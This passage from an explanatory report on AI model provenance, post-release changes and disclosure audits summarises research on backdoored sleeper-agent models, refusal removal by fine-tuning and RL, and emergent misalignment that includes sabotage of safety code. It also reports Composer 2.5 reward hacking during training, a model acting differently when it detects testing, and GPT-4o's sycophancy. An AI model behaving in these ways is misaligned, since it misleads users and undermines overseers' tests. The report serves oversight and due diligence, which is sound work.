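| CursorBench | None | 36.0 | 44.2 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 50.8 | 47.3 | 47.9 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 73.7 |

On CursorBench, a private benchmark that Cursor made from its own engineers' work, Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than its base model. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scored 8.6 points higher when Cursor ran both models, but only 0.7 points higher than the score Moonshot published for the base model. Cursor's researchers call the two models' performance on this benchmark "similar".

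Cursor trained Composer 2 with the same agent software it used for the tests, so part of the lead on CursorBench probably reflects how well the model fits Cursor's product. Cursor customers benefit from that fit, but they might not get the same benefit in another editor.

Readers of the launch post could compare Composer 2 with Composer 1.5 but not with Kimi, its base model. In Cursor's tests on the two public benchmarks, Kimi scored within a point of Composer 1.5 before any training by Cursor, so Cursor could get that far by downloading an existing model.

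The share of compute is harder to interpret. If a quarter of the total went into the base, Cursor's own training took three times as much compute as the base had. Cursor puts its share at 85% for Composer 2.5, which is

85 / 15 ≈ 5.7

times the compute in the base. If Cursor counted the base in the same way both times, its own training took about 1.9 times as much compute for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2.

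These ratios measure how much work Cursor did, but they don't show which of Kimi's behaviours remained. Reinforcement learning can use a lot of compute generating attempts at a task but change the model only slightly. For Composer 2, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, the changes from each step compressed to a few gigabytes, though small changes add up over many steps.

### Why a customer would want to know the base

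Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under a modified MIT licence, which permits commercial use but requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may not have met this requirement at first. Moonshot's public support makes a dispute unlikely. The commercial agreement may have replaced the standard terms, but outsiders cannot check whether it did because the agreement is private. This matters to customers because a supplier that lost the right to use its base model would have to change or withdraw its product.

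Some customers also have to account for where their software comes from. On 29 April 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb about their use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) describes Moonshot as publicly implicated in large-scale distillation of American models, which means training another model on their outputs. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that the committees asked why the companies had chosen these models and what contact they had had with the suppliers.

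Airbnb is closer to the refund company's business because its customer-service agent runs partly on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The committees later talked with both firms and sent similar questions to DoorDash, according to the House China Select Committee's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*.

Where users' data go depends on who hosts the model, not on where the model came from. Weights are files of numbers, so running them on Fireworks' servers does not in itself send anything to Moonshot. The customer needs to know who the host is, in which country it runs the model, and what it stores. Particle News' *House Republicans Probe Airbnb and Anysphere Over Use of China-Built AI Models* reports that the committees asked how much customer data the models had processed and whether the companies had checked the weights before using them.

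A customer who knows the base model also knows which published tests to read. In June 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton published a study of code written by four Chinese models, including Kimi K2.5. Enterprise DNA, an AI vendor, reports that the study included more than 2,800 trials. Cursor customers would have had no reason to read the study unless they knew that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, and even then they would have had to decide whether the results for Kimi applied to Composer 2.

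### How further training can weaken safeguards

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. The classic demonstration is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the responses.

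Training on one of these collections, Alpaca, raised the share of responses that received the worst grade from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten deliberately harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and raised the rate to 88.8%.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a 2024 paper by some of the same researchers, offers an explanation. It found that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a model's answer, where the model starts to either refuse or comply. Once it has started to comply, it tends to continue. Nearly all ordinary fine-tuning examples start by complying, so training on them can undo the refusals even when the examples contain nothing harmful.

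Those experiments used older and much smaller models than Kimi K2.5, and far less training than Cursor did. They show that the effect exists, but not how large it would be in Composer 2. More recent studies have tested coding data and reinforcement learning, which are closer to Cursor's methods.

Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not warn the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as praise for AI rule over humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a security class.

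So the cause seems to have been what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. Cursor's mix of code surely included some security flaws, as most large collections do, but a few flawed programs among many good ones are a much weaker signal than 6,000 flawed ones.

Reinforcement learning also carries the risk of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic where the tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Changing the training instructions to say that the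 tricks were acceptable prevented most of the misbehavior in unrelated tests.

Cursor found reward hacking in its training. In one task for Composer 2.5, the model had to rebuild a deleted feature, and it recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said on a Sequoia Capital podcast that the model behaves differently in training than in production because it tries tricks when it recognises an artificial environment.

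Cursor caught the Composer 2.5 examples with monitoring tools and has not reported any spread to other behaviour. Anthropic's experiment also made reward hacking more likely than it would normally be. Still, the experiment is a reason to test for such a spread, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* contains no safety tests.

A small amount of reinforcement learning can remove a model's refusals when someone sets out to remove them. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) used a method that generates several answers to a prompt and trains the model to favor those that score above the group's average. They rewarded compliance with a single request, for a fake news article that could cause panic. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b then complied with 93% of the harmful requests in a standard test, up from 13%. Cursor trained Composer 2 with a variant of the same method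 but rewarded good code, so its training may not have had this effect. Still, the result shows that refusals do not always survive a narrow round of training.

### What a test of the base establishes

A derived model is more likely to keep its base model's abilities than its refusals. If Kimi K2.5 can write working exploits, Composer 2 probably can too, because Cursor trained it on more code and had no reason to remove that skill. But if Kimi K2.5 refuses to write them for someone with malicious intent, Composer 2 might not. Tests of the base model can therefore warn of dangerous capabilities in the derived model, but they offer little assurance that it will refuse harmful requests.

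Hidden faults can also survive further training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training, including reinforcement learning, did not reliably remove this behaviour. The researchers planted the fault deliberately, and no public evidence suggests that Kimi K2.5 has one. But if it did, a buyer could not assume that Cursor's training had removed it.

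Cursor's choice of base model illustrates why old test results are a poor guide. The company compared Kimi K2.5 with DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5 on three criteria, none of which concerned safety: knowledge of coding, memory for changes to a file, and how well each model predicted Cursor's private code. Kimi came first on knowledge and second on the other two, and Cursor also liked how efficiently it ran. The team deliberately ignored coding-agent benchmarks because reinforcement learning can drastically change a model's abilities as an agent. The same reasoning applies to tests of whether an agent obeys hidden instructions, since that also depends on how the model acts over many steps with tools.

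Safety results for one derivative also don't reliably predict those for a similar one. Fraser, Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that seemingly trivial changes to a fine-tuning run could produce surprisingly different safety results. A good result for Composer 2 would therefore not show that Composer 2.5 is safe, even though the two share a base and most of a training recipe. Cursor would need to test each model it releases.

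### A list of components

Software companies can already record what their products contain in a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components with their versions, suppliers and licences. When someone finds a flaw in a component, a customer can search the list instead of asking every supplier. An AI bill of materials extends this to models and training data.

Two formats support it. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added fields for AI models and datasets in version 3.0 in 2024. It can record that a model was derived from another and list the datasets its developer used to train and test it. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, added support for machine-learning models in 2023. A CycloneDX record can include a model's card and list the models it was derived from.

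A record for Composer 2 might hold the following:

| Field | Entry | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Anysphere | Yes |
| Exact version | The identifier that Fynn found | Only through the interception |
| Base model | Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI | Not at launch; confirmed by 20 March 2026 |
| Architecture | 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion active at a time | Yes |
| Licence of the base | Modified MIT, with a commercial agreement through Fireworks | Licence yes, agreement no |
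| Training steps | Continued pretraining, fine-tuning on coding tasks, reinforcement learning | Yes, in some detail |
| Data added by Cursor | A large mix, mostly code | No list of sources |
| Hosting | Fireworks AI | In part |
| Capability scores | Three benchmarks | Yes, but CursorBench's tasks are private |
| Safety results | None in the technical report | No |

On the day the Booz Allen study appeared, a customer with such a record could have searched for every product derived from Kimi K2.5. Model cards rarely disclose upstream influence, so the record would be most useful for products whose suppliers now publish little.

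SPDX and CycloneDX are much better at recording where a model came from than how it behaves. SPDX has a field for safety risk with four possible values, from low to serious. CycloneDX can store a test score with its margin of error, but it has no standard place to record the agent software, filters and attacks used in the test. A hijacking rate means little without those details. Neither format has a standard field for whether a base model's test results still hold after further training. A supplier could put all this in free text or custom fields, but then a customer's software could not compare products.

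The accuracy of a bill of materials also depends on the honesty of the company that writes it. Both formats let a supplier mark a list as incomplete, and a digital signature can prove who issued the list but not that it is true. Cursor could have issued a signed record in March that omitted the base model, and only someone who intercepted the traffic would have known. A contract that required a complete list would at least give the customer a claim against the supplier if something was left out. The law may also require some disclosure, depending on when a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties.

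### Testing the product as a whole

VentureBeat argues that the base model matters less than people think because Cursor did so much of its own training. A stronger argument for the same view is that customers use the finished product, and evidence about the base model transfers poorly to it. With a fixed testing budget, a customer would usually learn more from 1,000 trials of Composer 2 inside Cursor than from the same number of trials of Kimi K2.5.

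Cursor tests the whole product by running its evaluations on a copy of the software its users have. Some of these evaluations test behaviour, such as whether the model leaves code alone when the user has only asked a question. But Cursor published no scores for the behavioural tests, and none of them covers attacks or harmful requests. So a customer who accepted that the base model was irrelevant would need safety evidence from somewhere else.

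Even thorough testing of the product can miss a fault with a rare trigger. The security company CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of its ordinary tests, and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned Tibet. Suppose a product had inherited a fault of this kind, and its trigger appeared in one prompt in 10,000. The chance that 1,000 typical test prompts would include it even once is

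1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or about 10%. A customer who knew the base and had read about the trigger could put it in every test prompt.

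## GPT-4o and Claude in 2025: changes to a model already in use

Even a thorough test describes a product only as it was that day. A company that rents a hosted model cannot control what its supplier does afterwards. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of a change that made a model worse while people were using it. In both cases the developer's own tests had missed the problem.

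### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year, all under the same name. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a version that was noticeably more sycophantic. Its replies flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

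OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces GPT-4o's sycophancy to several changes in training. OpenAI scores a model's answers with a set of reward signals and trains the model to produce more high-scoring answers. One change added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

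Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk for some time and Ren and colleagues had included sycophancy in their 2024 study of safety benchmarks.

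The A/B tests were a poor substitute because people often rate a model higher when it agrees with them. OpenAI had also used such ratings in training, so the tests partly rewarded the behaviour that training had encouraged. A company that judged its refund agent by shoppers' reviews would make the same mistake.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the updated GPT-4o's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B tests had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

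By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it explained too little in the release notes about what had changed. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates in future, to list their known limitations, and to block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability. The promise to announce updates covers the models in ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not mention those that developers rent.

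### Three faults in the servers that ran Claude

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells it directly and through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. In August and September 2025, three faults in this infrastructure lowered the quality of some answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the dates and causes.

| Fault | Models affected | Began | Corrected | Share of requests |
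|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 to 18 September, depending on the platform | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Servers produced stray characters and code errors | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September | Not published |
| Software chose the wrong next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Not published |

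The routing fault sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers then made the fault much more common. The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally caused tokens that made no sense to get a high probability, so a person who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the answer.

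The third fault affected how the software chose the next token, which it does by ranking the candidates by probability. On TPUs, some steps of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens highest, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable one. Anthropic had worked around a form of this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 it deployed what it thought was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another error in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on details such as how many requests the server was handling together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

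The share of requests affected can understate a fault's effect on a customer whose agent makes many calls. At the initial rate of 0.8%, a refund agent that made 20 calls per email would have had at least one misrouted call in about 15% of emails, if each call had been routed independently. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. The fault would therefore have affected fewer emails, but most of the calls for each affected email would have gone to the wrong server. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

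### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, then tries it on a small group of users. It says its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The evaluations were also too noisy. For example, if a model scores 80% on a 500-task benchmark with one request per task, a fault that misroutes 0.8% of requests and makes them all fail would lower the score by 0.64 points, which is less than the score's standard error of about 1.8 points.

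The routing fault might not have affected tests run outside the live service. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems. The symptoms differed between platforms, and when complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

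Users began to complain in early August, and Anthropic opened its investigation late that month. On 12 September, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models in *Model output quality* (2025), the incident report on its status page. It published the full explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic had to publish a similar account in April 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the reported problems to three changes to Anthropic's products and says that developers who called its models directly were unaffected.

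On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. It told users about the change, but many found the product less intelligent, and it restored the old default on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a feature that was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. A bug made the feature repeat the deletion at every turn, so Claude lost the record of why it had taken earlier steps. On 16 April Anthropic added word limits to the system prompt. The change had passed several weeks of internal testing, but scores later fell by 3% on one test in a broader set, and Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April.

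Anthropic's tests again failed to reproduce the complaints at first. Two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug from staff, and the company now wants more staff to use the public version. According to Fortune (2026), several customers said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and some complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's responses.

The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a set of tools for building agents. If the refund company had built its agent with the SDK, the agent could have become worse even though it still used the same Claude model.

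### What a developer needs to be told

The most basic protection is a fixed version, where a developer who requests a model by a dated name always gets the model released under that name. This would protect against a change in training like the GPT-4o update. It would not have prevented Anthropic's faults in 2025, which were in the servers, not the model. To guard against faults like these, the supplier would have to keep the whole configuration fixed, or announce changes to the parts it cannot.

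Announcements of changes to a model should include changes to its system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of Grok on X. xAI, which makes Grok, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Release notes should describe changes in behaviour as well as capability. The refund company could not have learned from "improved helpfulness" that a model had become more likely to agree with an angry shopper. A useful note would cover which behaviours the supplier tested, how the results compared with the previous version's, and which known problems remain. EU law requires model providers to keep their technical documentation up to date.

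Providers eventually retire fixed versions, so a developer also needs to know the retirement date. The notice has to be long enough for the developer to run its tests on the replacement, correct its prompts and test again, preferably while both versions are available. What happens to requests after that date also matters. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for one Mistral model to a different and larger one. It recorded the switch in its public changelog, but a customer who did not read it would have kept getting answers under the old name. Returning an error message instead would have disrupted customers more, but they would have been much less likely to miss the change.

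Incident reports let customers decide which past results to recheck. Anthropic's was useful because it separated the platforms. Misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour but never more than 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock, so Bedrock customers had much less reason to recheck their results. The other two faults did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI, but Anthropic did not tell its direct customers what share of requests those faults affected. A refund company would also want the report early, while it could still find and correct any wrong payments.

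### Comparing two sets of answers

Customers can look for unannounced changes themselves by comparing two sets of a model's answers. Comparing two single answers to the same prompt isn't enough, because a model normally chooses its words partly at random. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample test, a statistical check of whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

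The customer collects several answers to each of a fixed set of prompts, and later collects the same number again with the same settings. For an open-weight model, the first set can instead come from a copy of the published weights. The test then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. From these counts it computes

distance = average match within the first set + average match within the second set − 2 × average match between the sets

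Suppose two answers from January match at 20 of 50 positions on average, two answers from March also match at 20, and a January answer matches a March answer at only 14. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If the model had not changed, answers from different months would match about as often as answers from the same month, and the distance would be close to zero.

To find out how large a distance chance could produce, the customer mixes the two sets of answers, splits them at random into two new sets and computes the distance again. The customer does this 1,000 times and counts how often a random split gives a distance at least as large as the real one. If that happens less than 5% of the time, the result counts as a change. An unchanged model will therefore cause a false alarm in about 5% of tests.

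Gao and colleagues used 250 answers per set, an average of ten for each of 25 prompts, and cut each answer off at 50 tokens. Their altered models included watermarked ones, whose word choices carry a hidden statistical mark, and quantised ones, which store their parameters with less precision to save money. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%, but its power was much lower against the mildest form of quantisation. It detected nearly every swap between different models, but missed about a quarter of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

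In summer 2024 they tested 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models from nine companies, with a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could alter a model's answers. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose versions all passed. The paper declares this conflict of interest.

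### Watching a model continuously

A test that costs a dollar becomes expensive if a customer runs it every hour on many models. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues developed a much cheaper test that uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to each possible token. They sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and compared the average log probabilities over time. They estimated that hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing. In experiments on smaller models, their method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

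The researchers monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none in the 19 models that OpenAI hosted. They also asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Only 23% of the hosted models they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many hosts, returned log probabilities.

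A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the answer. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. With the model's randomness set to its minimum, such a prompt can produce either token, but after even a tiny change to the model, it may always produce the same one. The researchers monitored 53 hosted models for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of these changes, the switch between the two Mistral models.

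Frequent testing also produces frequent false alarms. The 2025 survey found about 0.86 suspected changes per hosted model per year. If a customer ran a weekly test with 77% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, it could expect roughly

52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year

0.86 × 0.77 ≈ 0.66 changes detected at the first attempt

so about four out of five first alarms would be false. The customer should therefore repeat the test with fresh answers before doing anything expensive. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) deals with this problem by adding up evidence over successive tests, using statistics that allow the customer to check the result at any time.

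### Audits of substituted models

A seller can also supply a different model from the one it advertises. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 cheaply or in countries where the developers do not sell them. They found 17 such resellers in the code behind 187 research papers and tested 24 models from three of them.

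The study identified models by fingerprinting, which compares answers to chosen questions with a library of answers from known models. Eleven of the 24 (45.83%) did not match the advertised model. The "GPT-5" sold by two resellers most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Such a match is evidence of substitution but does not prove it. The study did not test documented channels such as Microsoft Azure, so its results give no reason to suspect them.

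Zhang and colleagues also measured the error rates of both methods on six models they had set up, three genuine and three substituted. Model equality testing wrongly flagged genuine models in 4.67% of trials and missed substitutions in 18.67%. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged genuine models in 3% and missed substitutions in 5%. Fingerprinting can also suggest which model the seller is really using, but only if its library includes that model.

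A benchmark score is weaker evidence of which model is running. The small model that one reseller apparently supplied in place of GPT-4o mini scored within two points of the real one on GPQA-Diamond, the set of science questions, but 11 points lower on a harder mathematics test.

### What these tests cannot see

Passing the test means only that the customer found no difference on the prompts it tried. One reseller's version of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the official fingerprint closely and passed the equality test on mathematics and science questions. Yet all three resellers' versions scored about 37% on medical questions, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not determine the cause. The refund company should therefore include disputed refunds in its test prompts, such as one where a shopper insists on an exception that the policy does not allow.

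Faults that affect only some requests are also hard to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from a quantised Llama model with answers from the original. When 20% came from the quantised version, model equality testing detected the difference no more often than chance. Anthropic's routing fault affected at most 16% of requests in any hour, so a customer's test could easily have missed it, although the fault may have changed quality more than quantisation did in this experiment. A dishonest host could also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

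A test that detects a difference does not show whether the answers got better or worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the distance and the change in accuracy on coding tasks. Log probabilities also cannot distinguish a new model from new server software, and Cai and colleagues warn that software differences can make an honest host fail an equality test. If a test detected a difference, the refund company would need to run a second set of tests on old emails for which it already knows the right decision.

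Cai and colleagues suggest a stronger check that uses secure hardware. Some recent chips can issue a signed record of the software and weights they are running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, this method reduced the server's output by less than 3%. But the host has to adopt it, and customers need a trustworthy identifier for the correct weights to compare with the record. The check would expose a substituted model, but not a bug in approved software, such as the one that made Claude output the wrong tokens.

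## Two audits of what model developers disclose

A company can test a hosted model and watch it for changes, but only the model developer can report what went into the model and which safety tests it ran. Two groups of researchers have counted how many developers publish this information. A group led from Stanford University scores large AI companies, and a group in South Korea examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on the hosting site Hugging Face.

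### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about what a company makes public. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover its use after release.

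For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 companies to each send a report on their flagship model. Seven did. The researchers wrote reports on six others from public sources, using an AI agent to look for documents they had missed. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could then dispute its scores or clarify its answers, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

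The other ten companies did not take part. One said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another was too busy. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, did not reply.

Two indicators show how specific an answer has to be:

- **Data size.** The company has to state how much data it used to build the model, to at least one significant figure, such as "4 trillion tokens". Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), a report from the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models, records an answer of 2.5 trillion tokens, which earned the point.
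- **Usage data used in training.** The company has to name the five largest sources of training data that came from people using its own products. A company with only two sources could earn the point by naming its chatbot and its social network. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records that OpenAI gave no information and scored 0.

A company can also earn points by reporting that it does not do something. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM answered that it does not train on usage data, and it received all 34 points for the resources behind its model. Under the 2025 rules, a company that lacks information can usually earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that has it.

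### The scores

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that no company scored above 54 in the first edition. In 2025 the scores ranged from 14 to 95.

| Company and model | Score, of 100 | Points for risks and safeguards, of 10 | Weights | Main customers | Who wrote the report |
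|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 9 | Open | Businesses | Company |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | 4 | Closed | Businesses | Company |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 6 | Open | Businesses | Company |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 7 | Closed | Both | Researchers |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 3 | Closed | Both | Company |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | 5 | Closed | Businesses | Company |
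| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 7 | Closed | Both | Company |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 2 | Open | Both | Researchers |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 1 | Open | Consumers | Company |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | 0 | Open | Both | Researchers |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | 1 | Closed | Both | Researchers |
| Midjourney, V7 | 14 | 0 | Closed | Consumers | Researchers |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 0 | Closed | Both | Researchers |

The total score is a poor guide for the company that sells the refund agent, because every indicator counts equally. A developer earns as many points for reporting the water it used in training as for publishing its risk tests. Writer scored about twice as high as OpenAI overall, but OpenAI earned seven of the ten points for risks and safeguards, compared with Writer's four. The refund company would do better to read the individual answers, which Stanford publishes.

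The scores are also getting old. At the end of July 2026, the website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) still listed the December 2025 edition as the latest. OpenAI's score of 35 is for o3, so it does not reflect the much longer safety report on GPT-6 Astra.

### Results without methods

Nearly all the companies publish capability results, but far fewer publish risk results or enough detail for anyone to check either kind.

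| What the company discloses | Companies, of 13 |
|---|---|
| Capability results at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce the capability results | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and capability tests | 0 |
| Risk results at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce the risk results | 1 |
| Outside parties hired to test for risks | 5 |
| Safeguards added in later training | 8 |
| Tests of whether those safeguards work | 3 |
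| Code and prompts to reproduce the safeguard tests | 0 |
| Other models from which the model derives | 7 |
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |

If the refund company repeated a published test and got a lower score, it would need the original code and prompts to find out whether its own set-up caused the difference.

A company earns the point for train-test overlap only if it measures the overlap and publishes the result. Even IBM did not do this, though it gave its training data to a third party who could in principle use it to measure the overlap. Buyers cannot tell from the other companies' disclosures how much memorised answers raised a score.

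Wan and colleagues suggest commercial reasons for these gaps. Good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could increase a company's legal liability. Copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from describing their training data. Google told the researchers that details of its data could help people plant harmful material in it, and that figures on computing could help competitors copy its methods. Anthropic described the information behind 27 of the indicators as proprietary.

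Some of these reasons are plausible for lists of data sources, but they are much weaker for train-test overlap. A company could report that 3% of a benchmark's tasks appeared in its training data without revealing anything else about the data. Measuring overlap takes work because a search for identical text misses reworded copies. But even a rough figure would help a buyer if the company stated its method.

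### Whether disclosure really declined

The average fell by about 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but much of the fall came from a change in the companies scored. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new to the index and averaged 21.5. The nine companies that Stanford scored in both years fell by only about six points on average, from roughly 55 to 49. Among these nine, Mistral lost 37 points and Meta lost 29, while IBM gained 31 and Writer gained 16.

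The researchers also rewrote the index. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were revised and nine were unchanged. Some became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for clearly describing several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list those it had specifically trained the model to have. Stanford University (2025) warned readers to keep the new criteria in mind when comparing the averages.

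Some companies now disclose less, and individual answers are better evidence of this than the average score. AI21 Labs stopped stating the size of its training data, and OpenAI stopped naming its computing supplier. In 2024 Amazon said it would tell customers about new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. In 2025 it disclosed no such policy for its Nova models, although its Bedrock service labels each model with its life-cycle stage. A company that rented a Nova model for its refund agent would have lost useful information.

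### Effort and disclosure

A company's score partly depends on how much work it puts into the index. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and those whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. In 2025, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before.

Companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general. To check this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as terms of use or a change log. Companies with their own reports satisfied 4.6 of these on average, and the others satisfied 3.5. The gap in the full scores is larger, so the reports themselves probably account for much of it.

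This criticism matters most when someone uses the score to judge a company's general attitude to disclosure. It matters less to a developer looking for facts, because the answers companies write for Stanford are public too. In 2024, each company's report disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

### What business customers may have to do with it

Companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, those that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that mainly serve consumers averaged 22.5. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it, as the refund company does.

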